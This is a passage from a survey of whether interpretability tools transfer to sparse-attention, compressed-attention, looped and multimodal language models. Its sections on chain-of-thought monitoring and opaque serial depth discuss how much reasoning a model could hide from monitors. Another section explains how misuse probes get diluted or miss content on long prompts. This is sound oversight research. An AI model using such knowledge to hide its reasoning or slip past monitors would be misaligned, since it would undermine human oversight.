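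Nearly all of the loss came from three heads, which Zhang and Chen call *blind heads*. They attend to the needle if its block is available, but the selector usually leaves it out. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score does not find them, because it ranks heads that already reach the needle higher. Zhang and Chen instead blended each head's output under selection with its output under full attention,

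$$o(\alpha) = o_{\text{selected}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{full}} - o_{\text{selected}}),$$

and used gradients to calculate how much each head's blend raised the probability of the right answer as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. This takes hours on one GPU. It extends attribution patching, a cheap approximation to activation patching, so here an established method transferred after researchers adapted it to the selector.

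| Model and selector | Heads given full attention | Accuracy with the selector | Accuracy after the fix | Full attention everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, averaged keys | 3 of 64 | 54.1% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| NSA-8B, learned block selection | 4 of 64 | 14.1% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R gates | 18 of 288 | 29.8% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MoBA (easier task) | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

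The first three rows count key-value heads, and the last counts query heads. NSA-8B shares its original weights with MiniCPM4.1-8B, and its four heads include the same three blind heads, so that finding transferred to another selector. The broader idea that a few heads account for the loss did not hold for MoBA.

The test text also matters, since the method flagged no heads when a single needle was placed among repeated filler sentences. Giving the blind heads full attention in this family's base model lowered accuracy at finding a text's most common words from 45.5% to 33.9%, so these heads are not simply defective.

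### When one weight covers many tokens

DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, compresses the text before attention reads it. Each stored entry summarises a block of tokens. Leaving out an overlap between neighbouring blocks, *DeepSeek-V4* defines an entry as

$$c_i = \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} s_j \odot c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is token $j$'s own entry and the mixing weights $s_j$ sum to one over the tokens, separately for each coordinate. V4-Flash has 41 layers that attend to the whole text in this way, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). In 21 of them an indexer picks 512 entries, and in the other 20 the heads read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens.

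This breaks the most basic step of head analysis, because an attention weight no longer corresponds to a single token. A researcher also can't divide the weight among the tokens in fixed proportions, because each token's contribution depends on the query. Suppose a block has two tokens with entries $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The mixing weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for the first coordinate and 0.5 each for the second, so the compressed entry is $(3, 1)$. A head with the query $(1, 0)$ gives the block a score of 3, which comes entirely from the first token, while a head with the query $(0, 1)$ gives it a score of 1, which comes entirely from the second.

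The example also suggests a repair. With normalisation held fixed, the block's score is a sum over its tokens,

$$q^\top c_i = \sum_j q^\top(s_j \odot c_j),$$

and what the head copies from the block splits in the same way. A researcher could use these terms in place of token-level weights, though only ablations could show whether they identify the tokens that matter. The retrieval score would also need a new definition, since it asks which single token a head attends to most. Replacing "token" with "block" would make the test much easier to pass in layers where a block has 128 tokens.

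Interventions also become coarser. Each cache entry serves as both key and value for every head in the layer, so editing it changes both how strongly the heads attend to it and what they copy. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that the cache no longer holds an independent entry for each token. To patch one token, a researcher has to recompute every compressed entry that includes it.

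Steering without changing the selection is also harder than in a mixture-of-experts model. V4 computes the indexer's queries and the main heads' queries from the same compressed vector, and it computes the weights of the indexer's heads directly from the layer's input. An engineer could keep a token's indexer queries and weights fixed by removing the parts of a steering vector that affect the compressed vector or the weights. But then the steering could not change any head's query in that layer. Steering earlier tokens would also still change the keys that the indexer compares with the queries.

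Two features of V4 make its heads easier to read. Each layer also attends to the most recent tokens uncompressed, so patterns over nearby text, such as those of previous-token heads, remain readable. Each head has a learned *sink* term in the denominator of its softmax, which lets its weights sum to nearly zero. An inactive head can therefore show up as a low total weight, whereas in older models it often puts its weight on the first token, as Wu and colleagues saw when retrieval failed.

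Researchers can still ablate a whole head or multiply its matrices, although the head's output now passes through two matrices before reaching the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues' September 2026 study of V4-Flash examined the model's residual streams, so it does not show whether V4 has recognisable induction or retrieval heads.

### Patterns over a million tokens

Even where a pattern is readable in principle, it may be too large to store. Over a million tokens, one head's full pattern has $10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{12}$ entries, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Half of them are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The newer designs have much smaller patterns:

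| Design | Entries each token can attend to | One head's pattern over a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Up to 1,000,000 | 2 TB, or 1 TB without the empty half |
| Token selection, as in DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 | About 4 GB |
| V4-Flash, cache compressed 128 to 1 | Up to about 7,800 | About 16 GB, or 8 GB without the empty half |
| V4-Flash, layers with an indexer | 512 | About 1 GB |

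These figures leave out V4's uncompressed recent tokens and the record of which entries the indexer selected. The full attention pattern is therefore easier to store in the architectures where a single attention weight is harder to interpret.

Researchers can answer many questions without the whole attention pattern. One token's weights over a million earlier tokens take up 2 megabytes per head, and computing the retrieval score requires only the weights for the answer's tokens. Storage becomes a problem when a researcher traces information through many intermediate tokens.

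*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reading attention over long texts. The method divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens and starts with a few long stretches of text for each block of queries. It splits each stretch in half, keeps the halves with the highest scores and repeats until only $k$ blocks remain. It then searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model still writes the same next two tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens, time grows as $T \log T$ and memory in proportion to $T$.

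Rosser and colleagues present Stream, which removes attention links, as a tool for million-token texts, but the experiments described here used at most 20,000 tokens. On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Stream removed 97–99% of links, and its stored attention patterns took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full ones. In needle-in-a-haystack tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, with texts of up to 20,000 tokens, it removed 90–96% of links and left a visible path from the needle to the answer.

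Stream can also miss needles, because at each step it scores a stretch of text by its first block alone and may discard a needle further along. Blind heads result from a similar failure. With heavier pruning, Stream lost needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Matching two output tokens is also a lenient test of whether the remaining links explain the model's behaviour, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims.

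Another way to keep the analysis manageable is to use the weights, which don't grow with the text. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) classifies heads from their query-key matrices without running the model on any data. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance over which each head attends stayed largely the same from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that retrieval heads remain after the context is extended. But when Rosser and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on key reasoning steps, they found different ones at different lengths. A head's role in a particular task may therefore change with length even if its typical range stays the same.

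### Do tools built on short prompts work on long ones?

Long prompts can cause probes to miss suspicious text even if the model represents everything as before. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, and 50 suspicious tokens score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.05 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 for one of 100,000. A threshold of 0.01 would flag the first prompt but miss the second.

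Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the probe, a harmless prompt triggers it 1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 63% of the time at 100,000 tokens.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that training probes on long prompts is hard even with strong infrastructure. Its new MultiMax probes generalised to long prompts better than probes that average over tokens. The best probes performed about as well as using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro as the classifier, at a fraction of the cost. The work informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed against misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. Probing therefore extends to long prompts, but a trained probe needs testing at the prompt lengths where it will be used.

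Wrong activations of sparse autoencoder features also add up in longer prompts. A feature that activates wrongly on one token in 100,000 does so about ten times in a million-token prompt. Steering may weaken as the prompt grows if an engineer steers only the tokens the model generates, because the prompt's keys and values stay unchanged and the heads have more unsteered tokens to attend to. The size of both effects depends on the model and has to be measured.

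### A stress test for claims about heads

Even if ablating a head still does damage after all these changes, and a probe can still read the task from it, the head may not perform the task. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) tested whether such evidence shows that a head performs a task. It used three dense transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

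Quirke first found heads whose removal damaged one kind of task more than the others. Probes on the top five heads identified the kind of task with 76–93% accuracy. Restoring a head's original activation in the same prompt often repaired most of the damage. Finally, Quirke moved a head's activation into a different prompt. If the head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model produce the sum.

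One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked promising on clock times because restoring it on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but moving in an activation from a control prompt with no change of operation raised it by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. All eight heads or head groups that had passed the repair test failed this one.

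Quirke ran the full test on about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and states that the result does not rule out a portable state. The method can detect some portable states, since adding a known task vector to an incomplete prompt raised success on comparisons from 27% to 80%. Adding the vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar edit could override the instruction in one of three training runs.

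This provides a baseline for newer architectures. If a head in DeepSeek V4 mattered for arithmetic but its activation did not transfer between prompts, compressed attention would not necessarily be the cause, because heads in ordinary transformers fail the same test. Finding a head in V4 that matters and is readable would also not show that it performs the computation researchers attributed to a similar head in another model.

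A single head may also be too small a unit. Zeng and colleagues transplanted three recurrent layers together in Qwen3.5-9B. The layers passed the kind of test that Quirke's heads failed, although they carried a choice of which key to look up rather than an arithmetic operation.

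## Can the tools follow computation in looped models?

In the language models discussed so far, each layer runs once per token. A *looped* or *depth-recurrent* model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces the next token, which adds computation without adding weights. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, appeared in February 2025, and researchers had applied lenses to it by July 2025.

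### How a loop works

A looped model can have three parts. Input layers turn the prompt into vectors $e$, the looped block $F$ updates a state $s$ over $r$ iterations, and output layers turn the final state into a prediction. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, distinguish two designs:

$$\text{carry: } s_0 = e,\;\; s_t = F(s_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{re-read: } s_0 = \text{noise},\;\; s_t = F(s_{t-1}, e)$$

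A *carry loop* receives the prompt once and afterward holds it only in its state. A *re-read loop* starts from a random state and receives the prompt again at every iteration. Developers train re-read loops with a varying number of iterations so that the loops learn to reach the same answer from any starting state.

| Model | Loop | Layers before, in and after the loop | Iterations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
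| Ouro-1.4B | Carry | 0, 24, 0 | 4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carry | 0, 48, 0 | 4 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | Carry | 2, 25, 1 | Up to 20 |
| Parcae-1.3B | Re-read | 8, 8, 8 | 8 on average |
| Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 4, 6, 4 | 16 on average |
| Huginn | Re-read | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average |

The depth can also vary by token. Ouro and LoopUS have an *exit gate*, a small trained component that predicts after each iteration whether to stop. The re-read models in the table have no gate, so the user sets the number of iterations.

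### What the loop does to the tools

When Huginn runs 16 iterations, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer executions, although the model has only eight layers. "Layer 12" is the second layer of the loop in its third iteration. A researcher has to decide whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder should cover one iteration or all of them. Editing a looped layer's weights changes every iteration. If the model has an exit gate, a patch can also change how many iterations follow, much as it can change which experts are chosen in a mixture-of-experts model.

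An engineer can add a steering vector once or at every iteration, and the difference depends on the kind of loop. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, describe some loops by an update of the form

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + Be + \text{(a non-linear part)}.$$

In a pre-norm carry loop, $A$ is the identity matrix and there is no $Be$. Leaving the non-linear part aside, a vector $v$ added after the first of eight iterations is still $v$ at the end, and adding it after each of the eight gives $8v$. In a version of Llama that developers converted into a re-read loop, $A$ scales its eigenvectors by at most 0.48. If $v$ lies along the eigenvector with that largest factor, adding it only after the first iteration leaves $0.48^7 v$, or 0.6% of its original size, while adding it after every iteration gives about $1.9v$. The non-linear part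 could strengthen or cancel the effect in either model, so these figures are only a first guess.

Olszowiec and colleagues found results consistent with this when they added random noise to the loop's starting state at the last token of the prompt. Noise 50 times as long as the state left the re-read models' rates of refusals and broken answers largely unchanged, as one would expect from models that always start from noise. Noise four times as long as the state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text. With noise twice as long as the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused 25% of safety-related requests instead of 73%. Of the 73 answers that changed from a refusal, only 12 followed the harmful request, and many of the others answered a harmless misreading of it.

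A steering vector added to the starting state of a re-read loop would therefore probably have little effect. Steering the prompt vectors $e$ or the state at every iteration would work better.

### How much reasoning could a loop hide?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring works best if the model cannot do long reasoning without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring how much unwritten reasoning a model could do by its *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens.

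To count the steps, they break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and count operations that can run in parallel as one step. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The true depth is the number of steps in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so published figures are upper bounds.

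For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $S$ the length of the text. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $S = 32{,}768$, each layer contributes 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 steps.

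| Model | Layer executions per token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary layers | 30 | 2,400 |
| A 4-layer block looped 32 times | 128 | 10,240 |

The looped model has less than a seventh as many layers to store but over four times the depth. This depth is still within the normal range, since Sheffield and colleagues find no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. But a user can double the depth of some looped models by running more iterations. The depth grows much more if early iterations can read keys and values that late iterations stored for previous tokens. Hidden computation can then continue from one token to the next, so the depth increases in proportion to the length of the text.

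*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) says that some safety experts were alarmed by reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A model's opaque depth depends heavily on which states count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, has 28.6 times the opaque depth of a comparable Gemma model if its intermediate states do not count as readable, and 1.1 times if they do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count a state as readable if people could reliably use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, so better lenses could lower a model's opaque depth. Sheffield and colleagues instead judge readability by how developers trained the model, and a looped state does not count as readable however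 well a lens decodes it.

### Do the iterations repeat the same work?

Blayney and colleagues' results suggest that looped models might need far fewer dictionaries than one for each layer at each iteration, which would be 128 for a 4-layer block looped 32 times. They ran four looped models on 256 maths problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its output at the 128th iteration. In Huginn, Parcae and the looped Llama, each layer soon settled on its own fixed output, so the state repeated the same cycle at every iteration. Ouro's state kept drifting, although its attention patterns remained similar over the first eight iterations.

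Once a layer's state stops changing between iterations, one probe or dictionary should work for all later iterations. But the loop is then no longer computing anything new, so a researcher interested in reasoning has to study the earlier iterations.

Ordinary transformers tend to mix information between tokens in early layers and refine the next-token prediction in late ones, and some looped models follow a similar pattern. Ouro goes through a similar sequence in every iteration. In the looped Llama, the input and output layers handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn's stages didn't resemble those of any known ordinary transformer, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to the way it normalises its residual stream at every layer.

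Attention heads also mostly keep their roles across iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues used eight statistics to describe where each head in the loop's last layer attends. They then divided how much a head changes between iterations by how much heads differ from one another. This ratio would be 0 for a head with a fixed role and about 1 for a head with no stable identity. It ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B, where about half of the change was a shift that all heads shared. A researcher could therefore use one list of head roles for all iterations, at least in that layer.

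### What lenses find in pretrained models

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning in Huginn. They gave it questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told it to answer immediately. They decoded the state after every layer with both the ordinary logit lens and a *coda lens*, which first runs the state through Huginn's two output layers.

The two lenses often decoded the same state differently. After the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". As a result, the rank of the final answer rose and fell with every iteration, whereas in ordinary transformers it tends to improve steadily. Blayney and colleagues' cycle would explain this pattern, because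 a lens that suits one point in the cycle may not suit another. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to work as input to both the next iteration and the output layers.

Lu and colleagues then tested for step-by-step reasoning on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model first worked out 2 × 3 and then added 1, a lens should show 6 becoming likely before 7. Instead, both rose together in the first few iterations. On grade-school maths problems without written reasoning, accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, it was 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strict the scoring was. Lu and colleagues used neither probes nor activation patching and do not rule out hidden reasoning that their lenses missed.

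Reading the state only at the end of an iteration avoids some of the trouble, because the output layers normally receive the state at that point. Olszowiec and colleagues read all eight of their models this way, including two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning. In six of them, the first iteration gave the final choice for 76–89% of the tokens in the answer. Huginn reached the final choice for 33% of tokens after the first iteration, and for 90% only after eight to 11 of its 16 iterations. By this measure, Ouro's exit gate stopped three to four iterations later than necessary, and LoopUS's stopped almost 17 later.

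The models' early decisions are only weak evidence against hidden reasoning, because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict and the few that depend on a difficult step hardly affect the average. The models did not change their predictions more often on harder maths problems, but they could write out their working, so they may have done the extra reasoning in the text instead.

The Jacobian lens has transferred less well. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Wang and Reid (September 2026) found that a lens fitted across Ouro's whole loop failed at the boundaries between iterations. In Huginn, the lens worked across only about two iterations.

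### Tasks where the steps are known

With ordinary text, researchers cannot know which intermediate results a model should have computed. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small looped models on a puzzle with known steps. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must find the node that lies a given number of hops from a starting node.

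In a model with four layers looped eight times, probes could read the nodes along the route in order, at roughly one hop per iteration, although nobody had trained the model to represent them. The logit lens also showed these steps, but in only one of the three training runs. To test whether the model used the states, the researchers replaced them with states from an input that had the same links but a different starting node. In two of the three training runs, replacing the states after the second iteration made the model finish the other input's route every time. In the third, this happened only when they replaced the states after the sixth iteration.

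Probing and patching both transferred, and the loop was easier to follow than an ordinary stack of layers. A 32-layer model without a loop could also learn the puzzle when trained with a lower learning rate. On four-hop questions, no node beyond the start appeared in its first 25 layers, and then all of them appeared within a few layers.

Sesodia and colleagues think Lu and colleagues may have missed steps in Huginn by using lenses without probes. Another possible reason is that Huginn was trained with varying numbers of iterations and on ordinary text, which rarely has one correct intermediate result per step. Sesodia and colleagues' own models have at most 26 million parameters, so the readable steps they found may not appear in a large model trained on ordinary text.

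Even a small model can take several steps in one iteration, as one with eight layers and four iterations did. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found that two looped designs solved the same kind of task differently. One re-reads the prompt, and it kept its current result at the answer position and updated it at each iteration. The other, the carry loop, passed the result along the prompt from token to token. A probe at the answer position would follow the first model's progress but could miss most of the second's. The two designs also differ in normalisation and masking, so re-reading may not explain the difference. Both models sometimes gave correct answers without representing every intermediate result, so a probe that finds no steps has not necessarily failed.

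### Steering what an iteration does

The same weights can do different work in different iterations, depending on the state they receive. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, used this to steer a small looped model that follows links in a graph. They kept its weights fixed and trained a linear map $J$ to adjust the state before one extra iteration:

$$s_{t+1} = F(J(s_t)).$$

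One map made the iteration advance by one link with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 48.2% without it. Another made the iteration advance by two links with 98.2% accuracy. $J$ acts on each token separately, so it cannot look up links itself and must rely on what the loop has already learned.

Patching showed that much of steering's effect comes through attention. Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B to track a letter as it passes between people. Steering this model raised its correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256, and copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from a steered run into an unsteered one raised them to 248. The same kind of patch recovered less of the effect in the small graph models, where it raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for full steering.

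Repeated steering was less reliable. Accuracy fell to 56.3% when Wu and colleagues applied the one-link map before three iterations in a row, and to 10.1% when they used a mixture of the two maps over eight iterations. A map fitted to one iteration receives slightly different states in the next, and the errors accumulate.

A tool that has already been fitted can still transfer between iterations if it captures something they share. Liang and colleagues found a direction in their re-read model that marks whether a step in the prompt has been used yet. They fitted it on steps 5 to 11 and tested it on step 14, beyond the longest chains in training. Making the step look used cut accuracy to 9.4%, and adding the direction restored it to 93.8%. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

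### What a normalised readout cannot show

The logit lens normalises a state before decoding it, so its reading doesn't depend on the state's length. In a loop, length can affect how much an iteration changes the state's direction. Suppose an iteration adds $(0, 1)$ to every state. The state $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, which points in a very different direction, while $(10, 0)$ becomes $(10, 1)$, which points in almost the same direction as before. The lens gives identical readings for $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, even though their directions will differ after the next iteration.

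*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this a *readout blind spot* and demonstrates it in looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters. The length of their states drifted greatly even though training checked the prediction after every iteration, because the check also normalised the state. Researchers can avoid this blind spot by recording the length alongside the lens output. It matters less for Ouro and Huginn, which normalise the stream inside the loop.

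### Vectors in place of words

Some models keep their reasoning hidden for much longer than a loop within one token. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in December 2024, feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Each such step adds the depth of a full pass through the model, so ten steps would take the 30-layer model above from 2,400 to 24,000. Several later designs also pass on something other than ordinary words:

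- Soft-token models feed back an average of word vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities.
- *Abstract chain of thought*, from April 2026, uses new tokens that have no meaning in human language.
- The *full-bandwidth transformer*, from August 2026, passes continuous vectors forward alongside its written tokens.

Researchers don't yet know whether lenses and probes can recover the steps of these models' computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it unclear whether Coconut's vectors count as readable, and mention that the logit lens might decode them. The lens is easy to apply because the vector comes from the place where the model would normally choose a word. But training makes the vector useful for the next step, so it may contain much more than the word the lens produces.

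Soft tokens look easier to interpret because each is a weighted average of words, and a researcher can list the words and their weights. It is harder to determine how the model uses these averages, which did not appear in pretraining. Abstract tokens are discrete, so researchers can count and swap them, but they would have to infer each token's meaning from examples, as they do with sparse autoencoder features. Puzzles with known steps would be a good first test for all these designs.

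### More hidden steps or fewer parts?

People who worry about looping cite the depth it adds. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that white-box tools can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect the tools to become less effective as models grow. But a looped model has fewer parts to explain. Huginn's loop has four layers of weights, while an ordinary model of the same depth would have dozens, and heads in looped models seem to keep their roles.

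Having fewer parts helps most with analysing weights, because a researcher can calculate a head's matrix products once for all iterations. It helps less with explaining a particular answer, because what the parts do depends on the state, which the researcher must trace through every iteration. For example, Wu and colleagues' graph model could advance by one link or two with the same weights.

Current pretrained looped models also seem to do little hidden reasoning with their extra depth. Huginn did far better on maths when it wrote out its steps. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on a looped model's states can predict whether its answer will be correct, but a language model that read only the visible text did about as well. These results offer limited reassurance, because the pretrained models studied have at most 3.5 billion parameters.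 The small models trained on puzzles do carry out several steps inside the loop, and researchers could follow them mainly because they knew which steps to look for.

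## Do tools built on text work on multimodal models?

The language models covered in earlier sections accept only text, but many newer ones also accept images, sound or video. Most of these multimodal models contain an ordinary language model, so an engineer could use an unchanged text-built probe or steering vector while the model processes a photograph. Researchers began connecting image encoders to frozen language models in 2021, and LLaVA, a popular open multimodal model, followed in 2023. White-box studies of such models also appeared in 2023, according to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*.

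### How images and sound enter a language model

In LLaVA 1.5, CLIP's image encoder $V$ cuts a picture into 576 patches and turns each into a vector. A small trained network $P$, the *projector*, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The language model then receives the sequence

$$X = [\,P(V(\text{image}));\; E(\text{text})\,],$$

where $E$ is the usual table of word vectors. From there, image tokens go through the same layers as words. Speech models can have the same layout. Ultravox, for instance, connects the speech encoder Whisper to Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026).

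The residual stream is still there, but image tokens may lie in a different region of it. Neo and colleagues note that the projector's outputs do not correspond to any words and are typically much longer than text vectors. Suppose every image token carries an extra displacement $u$ that no text token has. A probe then computes

$$w^\top(h + u) + b = (w^\top h + b) + w^\top u,$$

and nothing in its training on text kept $w^\top u$ small.

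Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon (2024), learn from text and images together from the start. They also have a residual stream, but they were not built from a text-only model whose tools could be reused, so researchers would have to build the tools on the model's own text inputs. Other models have no separate encoder, but *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), which covers Gemma4-12B, argues that they develop one internally. If so, text tools are probably least likely to work on images in these models' early layers.

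### Reading image tokens as words

LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position, so there was little reason to expect the logit lens to work there. Neo and colleagues applied it to 170 photographs with one large object each. In the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the object's name. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%.

Choosing the best layer for each image overstates the lens's accuracy, but requiring the exact name can understate it, since patches on a patterned sweater decoded to "diam" (for "diamond") and "cross". The lens transferred in the sense that Neo and colleagues used the model's own readout unchanged, but it missed most patches.

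Results also depend on the layer. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), LLaVA's image tokens for a plate were uninformative in early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. Later layers do not always decode better. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches in layers 26–28 decoded to commas and articles. After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) likewise reports that probes capture the interaction between image and text best in middle layers.

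Another difficulty is that the logit lens predicts the next word, while a researcher wants to know what the patch contains. On a patch showing a couch, the lens can give "potato", presumably because of the phrase "couch potato". *LatentLens* (2026) introduces a tool that instead compares the patch's activation with the language model's activations for words in real sentences, and it gives "couch". Its descriptions are easier to interpret than the logit lens's.

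Neo and colleagues tested which image tokens the model uses by replacing some of them with an average image token and asking it about small objects. They counted how many correct identifications became wrong.

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA 1.5 | Average number | Identifications lost, across three kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 13 | 15–33% |
| On the object and next to it | 33 | 51–87% |
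| Highest gradient-based importance | 40 | 36–50% |
| Random | 40 | 0–2% |
| Unusually long vectors (registers) | 3 | 0–5% |

The ablation method therefore transferred. Much of the information about an object stays near the object's position in the image, though the encoder seems to spread some of it to neighbouring patches. The register-like tokens that Darcet and colleagues described matter little for this task.

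A finding from text models also transferred in part. When a text model recalls a fact, it first adds information about the subject to the tokens that name it, and attention later carries the result to the last token. In a multimodal model, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last token. Blocking it in the middle-to-late layers reduced performance to 82% of the original, a larger drop than for any other single range of layers. Blocking it in every layer still left 67%, so the model must often get the information by another route.

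### Steering vision with vectors from text

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors on text-only models and added them to multimodal models derived from those models, such as PaliGemma2, which is derived from Gemma 2. Their most successful method took the difference between the mean activations on words that express a concept, such as a spatial relation, and on other words in the same sentences. They chose the layer and steering strength using 500–600 image questions and tested on 150 others.

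| Model | No steering | Best prompt | Vector added to text tokens | To image tokens | To both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

These are accuracies on questions about where objects are relative to each other. Because each multimodal model began as a copy of the text model, the finished vectors transferred without the kind of map that Sadeghi and Becker needed. Only the layer and strength had to be set again.

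The largest gain, 7.3 points, is 11 questions out of 150. Most of the benefit came from steering the words of the question, and steering image tokens alone helped by at most 3.3 points, so the table is stronger evidence that text vectors work on text inside a multimodal model than that they work on images. Gan and colleagues tested the effect on images more directly. They took the feature for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 and added it only to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture. As they increased the strength, the model's answer changed to orange and then to red.

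The average gain on five other data sets was 7.6 points, or between 4 and 5 without CLEVR. CLEVR is a set of synthetic scenes on which Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Gan and colleagues used prompting as their baseline, so it remains possible that disturbing the model in other ways would also improve accuracy. A vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations, so the vectors may affect more than what they are named for.

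### Dictionaries that the model must learn to fit

Text-trained sparse autoencoders are harder to reuse on images. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector and kept the language model frozen. The autoencoder therefore remained as valid for text as before, and any failure on images had to come from where the image tokens lay in the model's representation space.

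Until the last layers of Gemma 2, image tokens from an ordinary projector activated too many features, and the dictionary reconstructed them poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, image tokens did not come to resemble text in these ways at any layer. Testing only Gemma could have suggested that images and text always converge in the late layers.

Kravets and colleagues' remedy, VISTA, adds the dictionary's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss:

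$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\|\text{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell) - e^\ell\|^2,$$

where $e^\ell$ is an image token's activation at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is the set of constrained layers. Image tokens then fit the dictionary from the first layer. With Gemma-2-2B and the image encoder DINOv2, the share of images for which a top feature's label described something in the picture roughly tripled.

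To test whether the features had causal effects, the researchers subtracted or added feature directions on the image patches covering an object, for example to make the model stop mentioning a cat or call it a dog. A judge model gave 2 points for a clean edit, 1 if the edited model also invented other details, and 0 for a failure.

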